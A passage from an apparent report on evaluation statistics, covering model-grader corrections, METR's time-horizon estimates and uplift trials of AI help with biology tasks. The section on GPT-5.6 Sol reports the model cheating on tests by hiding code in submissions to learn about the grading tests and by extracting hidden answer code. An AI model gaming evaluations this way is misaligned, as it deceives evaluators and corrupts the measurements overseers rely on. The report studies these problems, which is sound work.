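| False alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement with people on acceptability | 90% | 95% |

The model grader agreed with people on 95% of the second model's answers but missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable ones. A grader that accepted every answer would have agreed on 92.5%. Agreement is easy to achieve when most answers are safe, which may be one reason the chat tests had less disagreement than the agent tests. Another may be that the agent tests had longer and more complicated records. The people grading the chat tests could also see the model grader's verdicts, which may have influenced them. For the agent tests, the network moved those verdicts off the main grading sheet.

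### Correcting the score

A tester who knows a grader's hit rate (h) and false-alarm rate (f) can reverse the formula to find the true failure rate, which is the reported rate minus f, divided by h − f. For the grader that reported 12.5%, this gives 7.5/75, or 10%.

The tester has to estimate both error rates from cases that people have graded. If people grade 200 random runs and the true failure rate is 10%, about 20 of those runs will be unsafe. A grader that flags 16 of the 20 has an estimated hit rate of 80%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 92%. From that uncertainty alone, the corrected failure rate could be between about 9% and 14%.

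Error rates from one model may also not apply to another. In the Japanese chat tests, correcting the second model's score with the first model's hit rate would give a failure rate of 5.4%, but people found 7.5%.

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the model grader's score without borrowing error rates. In its simplest form, it takes the grader's score on all the runs and adds the average difference between human and model grades on a random subsample. Suppose the grader flags 125 of 1,000 runs. People regrade a random 200 of them and find 4 unsafe runs it missed and 9 safe runs it wrongly flagged. The grader flagged a net 5 runs too many out of 200, or 2.5%, so the corrected failure rate is 12.5% minus 2.5 points, or 10%.

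The correction makes the interval wider, because it depends on only 200 human grades. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human grades the combined data are worth:

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where n is the number of human grades, N is the total number of runs, and ρ is the correlation between human and model grades. The formula applies to a refined version of the method, which relies less on the model grader when it tracks human grades poorly. In the example, ρ² is 0.46, so the data are worth about 318 human grades:

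| Grades used | Failure rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader, 1,000 runs | 12.5% | ±2.0 points |
| People, 200 runs | 10% | ±4.2 points |
| Both, combined | 10% | ±3.3 points |
| People, all 1,000 runs | 10% | ±1.9 points |

The uncorrected score has a narrow interval that misses the true rate of 10%.

evalstats, Arawjo's software package, applies this correction to nine common statistical tests. In simulations, the corrected tests kept false alarms close to the intended 5%, even when the grader had several biases at once. Uncorrected tests did not, and high agreement with people was no protection. For pass-or-fail scores, a grader with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false alarms about 37% of the time in one biased set-up. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers often call anything above 0.8 "almost perfect".) A slight bias towards one of two equally good systems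 is enough to create a difference, and a large sample makes it statistically significant.

The method works only if testers choose the regraded runs at random and haven't used them to tune the grader. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per system and a ρ² of at least 0.4. Below 0.2, the model grader adds too little to be worth using. The Japanese chat grader met the 0.4 threshold for the first model, with a ρ² of about 0.45, even though it missed half of the unacceptable answers. It fell short for the second model, with a ρ² of about 0.35.

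Thirty grades are too few when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 10%, 30 random runs contain about three failures, and occasionally none. If people and the model grader agree on all 30, the software treats the grader as perfect, but by the rule of three the grader could still be wrong on nearly 10% of runs. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary cases for each system, one miss and one false alarm, until the software has a safeguard.

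The correction also saves little work on a small test. If people had graded only 50 of the 156 tasks in each language, adding a model grader with a ρ² of 0.4 would have made the estimate about as precise as one from 69 human grades. Grading all 156 by hand, as the network did, was the better choice. The method is useful when there are thousands of runs and people can grade only a few hundred.

### When people disagree

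All of these corrections treat the human grades as correct, but human graders also disagree with one another. In the agent tests, annotators differed on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and on whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. In the chat tests, the four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their grades on a second reading, sometimes after seeing the model grader's answer.

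Some of the disagreement attributed to model graders is therefore human error. If two people each independently grade 10% of runs wrongly, they will disagree on 18% of runs. Even a perfect model grader would disagree with each of them on 10%.

Whether a difference between languages looks real can also depend on who did the grading. Australia and Japan both checked the English grades in the agent tests, and their pass rates were mostly similar. But on the 25 vague or risky requests, Australia's figures give Model B 3 passes and Japan's give it 7. In Mandarin, Australia's figures give Model B 12 passes out of 25. Comparing this with 3 passes in English gives a p-value of 0.01, but comparing it with 7 gives 0.24. Australia graded both languages, so its comparison may have used a consistent standard. Kenya graded Kiswahili and Japan graded Japanese, so a comparison of those two languages may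 reflect different standards.

After the chat tests, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) called for more detailed grading rules. Vij and colleagues also recommend that people grade without seeing the model's verdicts and check one another's work. They attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so up to a fifth may come from the graders. Measuring differences in strictness requires several teams to grade the same runs. In the agent tests, several teams did this for English, but only one national team graded each of the other languages.

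## METR's time horizon and its few long tasks

METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. It then estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. When the model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

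*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters extend this trend to predict when AI will be able to do weeks or months of work. For the strongest models, though, the estimated horizon depends heavily on a handful of long tasks.

### From passes and failures to hours

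METR's current suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays experts to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the influence of one very slow person. A model then attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

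p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. (This is a logistic function of the logarithm of t.) When t equals h, p is exactly one half, so the 50% horizon is simply h.

METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, which together imply a slope of about 0.6. A curve with that slope predicts success on 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 66% at four-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks.

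METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of four tasks counts as two. METR computes the interval with a three-layer bootstrap, which redraws families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

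Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that models would have plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks if the standard were 80% or 95%. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

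### Five tasks of 16 hours or more

The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, five of 16 hours or more, and none over 30 hours. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The upper end of the interval is nearly twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data.

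Part of the lopsidedness comes from the scale. With a slope of 0.6, raising the success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60% doubles the horizon from 12 hours to 24, while lowering the rate to 40% halves the horizon to 6. Errors of equal size in the success rate therefore move the horizon by more hours upward than downward.

The rest comes from the shortage of long tasks. METR has many medium-length tasks to show that a strong model's horizon isn't very short, but few long ones to show that it isn't very long. If Mythos Preview has the same slope as Opus 4.6, a 16-hour horizon would mean 47% success on 20-hour tasks, and a 55-hour horizon would mean 65%. Five tasks are hardly enough to distinguish these rates. On tasks near its own horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If the longest tasks split the same way for Mythos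 Preview, variation between tasks alone would give the average success rate on five of them a standard error of about 18 percentage points, as large as the gap between the two rates.

One task can therefore change the estimate a lot. As a simplified example, suppose a model always solves two of five 20-hour tasks and never solves the other three. With the slope fixed at 0.6 and no other data, its horizon would be 10 hours. If it also always solved a third, the horizon would be 39 hours. In the real fit, the shorter tasks reduce this effect. But when METR draws 80 families with replacement, any given family is missing from 37% of the samples and appears at least twice in 26%. A long task that is alone in its family is thus often left out or counted more than once.

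Adding long tasks helps narrow the uncertainty in time horizon estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks and that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But for the next model, Opus 4.6, the upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

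In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors conceded that the measure is easy to interpret but uses data inefficiently, and that the team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. This was sensible when the best models failed most long tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR can set an upper limit for a model only if it has hard tasks that the model fails, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

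### How the analysis changes the answer

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a shallower curve through its results falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimates in the January release, such as 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, predate this correction.

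METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) followed later that month and tested other modelling choices, focusing mostly on Opus 4.6, then the model nearest the limit of the task suite. If every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes had succeeded, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. This is because the fit penalizes confident errors heavily, so a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. Failures on short tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks, so a few careless mistakes on trivial tasks can make a model look better at day-long ones.

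| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8.4 hours |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for human times | 5.3 hours |

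METR checked each type of curve by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the model's results on it. The curve with a shared slope predicted best, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

The drop for private tasks comes almost entirely from five public machine-learning research tasks that METR's suite includes from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. For instance, it solved one task in every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the suite's public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. METR thinks the result illustrates how much a small number of tasks can matter.

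The correction for human times is the least certain. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest task lengths are probably overestimates, just as the highest of several noisy scores is probably too high. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how far the horizon rose, and extrapolating that trend back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon by roughly 30% for the best models, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

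METR points out that reasonable alternative analyses generally give estimates inside the published intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But every change in the table lowers the estimate, so 12 hours is probably not the best central estimate given METR's own evidence.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis posted under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, found an effect in the opposite direction. METR's averages leave out attempts by people who failed the task, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including these attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people widened the intervals by 14%.

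Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. In the same reanalysis, ErnestScribbler calculates that a consistent error in task lengths as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same amount cancels out of the trend. The error would not cancel if METR had given the harder tasks to faster people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

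### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the largest uncertainty came from grading. While testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

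| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, while the sampling interval under the standard rule spans a factor of eight.

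Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves tasks honestly. This may underestimate its ability, since a model that cheats might have been able to do the work. Counting cheating as success treats finding a flaw in a test as equivalent to a day or more of engineering. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks. It could also overstate the model's ability if the model cheats mostly on tasks that it can't otherwise solve. The remaining runs could rule out so little that the upper limit was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

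METR called none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, basing this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That trend is a reasonable guide to the capabilities of an ordinary new model, but evaluators cannot use it to tell in advance whether a model will depart from it.

### Comparing models and extending the trend

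*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is plainly more capable. Overlap is a poor test of whether the two models differ, because both attempted largely the same tasks and much of the between-task variation cancels when they are compared. For example, when METR moved its tests to new software, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 changed from 94 minutes (interval 49 to 171) to 78 minutes (39 to 150). These intervals mostly overlap, yet the difference was statistically significant in a task-by-task comparison. METR suspects that the old software's prompts and tools suited o3 slightly better.

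The shared tasks are less helpful for the trend over time. If the few long tasks happen to suit AI models, all the recent models will look too capable, and adding another model won't average out the error. The 2026 expansion showed how the mix of tasks can change the slope of the trend. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

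Forecasts combine this uncertainty with uncertainty about the starting point. One example is a forecast of when a model will reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6, this would take 11 months with a doubling time of 89 days and 16 months with one of 131 days. Starting from either end of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives a range of 4 to 14 months, even with the doubling time fixed at 89 days. Fitting a line through many models narrows this range, but the newest points affect the line's slope the most and are the least certain.

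Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth in horizons as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

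There is still good evidence that horizons have grown steadily. In the original paper, an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. Horizons have since grown from minutes to many hours, far more than any of these corrections could remove. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, but she still concluded that her forecasts from January 2026 had been much too conservative. The latest model's exact horizon, and whether growth has recently sped up, are much harder to establish.

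Applying the trend to real work requires a further assumption. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons projected from METR's data with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, models managed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The projections were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Forecasters had inferred those projected horizons from a general index of AI capability; METR had not measured them. Part of the gap also comes from how the horizon is defined, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even divided by ten, most recent projections would still be several times too long for that kind of work.

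*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new set of tests that METR published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they include tasks far longer than the old ones, which should help to set upper limits again, though these lengths are also estimates. Other new tasks are more open-ended and call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A program can check whether code works, but people have to grade tasks like this one, which brings back the disagreements between graders found in the language tests.

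## A laboratory trial of AI help for 153 novices

METR's time horizon describes what a model can do alone, but some risks depend on what a person can do with a model's help, such as whether a beginner could make a biological weapon. To measure this, researchers run an *uplift study*, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results. The people without AI can usually search the internet, which Anthropic treats as the most easily accessible alternative to a model.

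Each person in such a study counts as one observation, even if they try a task eight times, and researchers have to recruit, train, supervise and pay every extra participant. If the study is about weapons, each participant also learns something hazardous. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gives this as one reason for stopping at 100 people.

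### Eight weeks in the laboratory

By early 2025, models were beating biologists on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether this ability would help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested that question between June and August 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

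The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. Both groups could use search engines, videos and textbooks. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that screen for dangerous requests. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group the samples came from.

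Random assignment makes groups alike only on average. By chance, 15 people in the AI group had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with 7 in the internet group. If this difference had any effect, it probably favoured the AI group.

### Four people against five

Hong and colleagues preregistered their main outcome, which was the share of people who completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The counts for single tasks below were calculated from the published rates, differences and ratios.

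| Outcome | AI group (77) | Internet group (76) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Pipetting (preliminary task) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 |
| Producing a virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 |

Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead of the group without AI on the main outcome. A one-sided Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.76, so if AI help made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about three times in four.

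The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result. If AI help had doubled the internet group's rate, the AI group's expected number of completions would have been about ten. The trial could therefore have observed almost exactly a doubling and still reported no significant difference.

### How many people the trial needed

A *power calculation* shows in advance how large a study has to be. Suppose that 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% with it, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual two-sided 5% threshold. The number of people needed in each group, or arm, is about

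n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

An observed difference must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant. The 0.84 adds a margin for chance, because a true difference of exactly that size would reach the threshold only half the time. The first factor is 7.84, the variances add up to 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The result is 431 people per arm, or 862 in all. On the schedule of Hong's trial, they would spend about 134,000 hours in the laboratory. With 76 per arm, the chance of detecting the difference is only about one in five.

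A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, needs about 340 people per arm. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test but planned for a much larger effect. From pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Detecting that 21.6-point gap with 90% power takes only about 75 people per arm, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap.

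The plan failed because the core tasks were much harder than expected. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting success rates of 12% and 27%. Using the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. A larger pilot study might have revealed the problem.

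### Which effects the trial rules out

"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. For the core tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or raised it about two and a half times. The interval includes a doubling, from 6.6% to about 13%, but excludes a tripling, to about 20%, and the 40% that the researchers had planned for.

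The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect under its conditions, but poor evidence against a moderate one. That distinction matters for policy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift. A fivefold effect on these tasks is very unlikely with mid-2025 models.

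Later models may be more helpful. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also found that a 2026 model recommended the right materials and method where a mid-2025 one had not. A repeat of the trial with newer models could turn out differently if bad advice was an important reason for the weak result, but better advice would help less if the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill that people learn only by doing. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the second explanation, but both explanations could easily be true.

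The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. The absolute success rates are therefore hard to apply outside the trial, and nobody knows whether AI would help more or less with the parts it left out.

### A better estimate from the same people

Nine completions provide very little evidence, but the five tasks together produced 279 successes, 150 of them in the AI group. After seeing how few people had finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the pass-or-fail results of all five. It used partial pooling across tasks and allowed for some participants being more skilled than others. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI help multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74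 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1.

Adding up the successes gives a ratio of only 1.15. Most of the successes came from pipetting and growing cells, which many people managed without AI. In pipetting, 78% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.3 if everyone in the AI group had passed. The model gives the harder tasks more influence on the ratio for a typical task.

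It also estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because it draws on evidence from the separate tasks, and the AI group did better on four of them. This is reasonable if AI help has a similar effect on all the tasks. But five tasks are too few to show how much the effect varies, and the evidence from DNA assembly suggests the opposite effect.

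Pass-or-fail results also lose information when most people fail. Someone who never started a task and someone who failed at the last step both count as zero. Hong and colleagues therefore divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. In a standard formula for planning such comparisons, the information per person is proportional to 1 minus the sum of the cubed shares of people at each level. If 5% pass and 95% fail, this is 1 − 0.05³ − 0.95³, or 0.14. If people are spread evenly over five levels, it is 1 − 5 × 0.2³, or 0.96. Recording the level reached would then give almost as much information as testing seven times as many people on a pass-or-fail basis.

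The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. In the trial team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the count is 16 of 17. The steps are far from independent, because the same people take all of them and nobody reaches the fourth without passing the third. The result is therefore much weaker evidence than getting at least 21 heads in 22 independent coin flips, which would happen about once in 180,000 tries. An analysis that treats each person as one observation per task puts the probability that AI help improved progress between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

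The formula also assumes that AI help improves the odds of passing each step by the same factor, which probably wasn't true for DNA assembly. The AI group asked for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, and fewer people in the AI group finished. An AI model that gets more people started without increasing the number who finish would look helpful on this measure but add little to the risk.

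Intermediate results can even be inconsistent with the final ones. In virus production, 14 people in the AI group passed the final test, but only 10 reached the registered halfway milestone, because the two criteria measured different things.

### Analyses chosen after seeing the data

The pooled estimate deserves less weight than a result from an analysis fixed in advance, because researchers who have seen the data can choose, even in good faith, the analysis that gives the more interesting answer. Each extra analysis also adds a chance of a false alarm, as with the comparisons between languages. Readers can correct for this only if they know which other analyses the team ran or would have run.

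Hong and colleagues limited the problem in several ways. They replaced their planned significance test with Fisher's test, which suits small counts better, and lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original. They made both changes before they knew which participants were in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the changes to favour either group. They fitted four versions of the Bayesian model, and all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates. They also labelled the pooled analysis post hoc, meaning chosen afterwards.

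Even planned analyses can support different conclusions. For growing cells, the p-value was 0.059 among all 153 participants and 0.025 among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The second is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but growing cells was one of four secondary outcomes, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. Excluding people who dropped out also weakens random assignment's protection against bias, since AI help may affect who stays. This result and the 1.42 are best treated as predictions to test in the next trial.

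### Smaller trials by developers

An early OpenAI study from 2024 tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had the model and half had only the internet, so each comparison was between two groups of 25. The experts with AI used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Participants wrote answers to five questions about stages of making a biological threat, and specialists scored them out of ten. AI help raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and a starting point for more research.

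None of the differences was significant after a correction for multiple tests. With 25 people per group, one test at the one-sided 5% threshold has 80% power only for effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. If the correction covered all 50 combinations of task, measure and type of participant, the effect would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same power. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that difference.

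Anthropic used even smaller groups in a trial described in its May 2025 system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Average scores were 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic reports these as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. It had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out danger. It released Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards and Sonnet 4 with its ordinary ones.

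The size of the groups makes that decision easier to understand. Anthropic gives a spread of ±13 points for the control group and Opus 4, and ±11 for Sonnet 4. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7, which includes 2.8, while Sonnet 4's runs from about 1.1 to 2.5. If they are margins of error instead, both intervals are wider and include 2.8. The upper threshold could not have been reached at all, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4.

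By April 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos Preview with biologists trained to PhD level, who had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. In an earlier trial, 10 people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer Opus model may have been less helpful, but the difference could also be due to chance or to the Opus 4.5 group being able to spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

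Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 failures notable, and the Mythos Preview group's average was not that low. Anthropic reports that this group still did significantly better than the internet-only group, although the latter had just six people. Despite the missed threshold, Anthropic applied safeguards to keep the model from helping people with basic training make known weapons. Specialists had also tested the model for dangerous help and rated how useful it was. Based on their ratings, its uplift trials and automated tests, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons.

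### Why the results seem to conflict

| Trial | People per group | Participants | What they produced | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 25 | Experts and students | Written answers | 0.25 to 0.88 points higher out of 10 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 | External recruits | Written plan | Scores 1.7 to 2.5 times as high |
| Hong and colleagues, 2025 | 76–77 | Novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI |
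| Anthropic, 2026 | 6–12 | PhD-level biologists | Written protocol | Fewer critical failures, but no complete protocol |

These trials tested different models with different people, and an average score can rise a lot without anyone succeeding. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, every participant made at least one critical failure, including those whose plans scored well. A ratio of average scores also measures something different from a ratio of completion rates, so Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 can't be applied to Hong's upper limit of 2.62.

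A larger study also shows the gap between written and practical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of that interval is almost the same as the high end of the interval for a typical laboratory task. Both results can be right, because an AI model can answer a written question but can't handle cells in the laboratory.

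People also failed to get the best out of the models. Zhang and colleagues report that models working alone often beat novices who used them. On one virology test, novices with AI scored 28% and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices could gain more from the same models by learning to use them better.

### Deciding before the evidence is conclusive

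The main argument for acting on inconclusive data is that the two possible mistakes are not equally harmful. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that significance tests mainly guard against false alarms, while in this field missing a danger may be far worse. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 20 times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one. Safeguards are then worth adding whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. A trial with 36% power can easily miss an effect, so the probability can still be well above 5% after an inconclusive result.

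A rule that allowed release unless a trial found significant uplift would also reward developers for running small trials, which are less likely to find it. Requiring developers to rule out dangerous uplift reverses this incentive, because only a larger trial can narrow the interval enough.

Critics can reply that the factor of 20 is invented, and that if the imagined harm is a pandemic, someone can always choose a number large enough to justify any restriction. Safeguards also hinder legitimate biologists, which is presumably why Anthropic allows exemptions from its filters. And if ruling out danger takes hundreds of people and many months, newer models will have replaced the tested one before the trial ends, so precautions meant to be temporary could become permanent. Judging by Hong's result, written trials may also overstate the danger.

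The case for caution is strongest when safeguards are easy to remove and the developer says in advance what evidence would lead it to remove them. Researchers could gather more evidence without putting 862 people in a laboratory. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1, urged the company to enlarge its human-run evaluations and work with outside testers. A study designed to measure partial progress could also detect smaller effects with the same number of people.

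Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 was cautious but discretionary. The company had set a threshold of 2.8, measured 2.53, and then decided that this was too close. Another developer could use the same discretion to excuse a result slightly above its threshold. A rule requiring the whole interval to lie below 2.8 would have led to the same safeguards for Opus 4 without anyone having to make a judgement after seeing the score.

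## Three government institutes, one model, different scores

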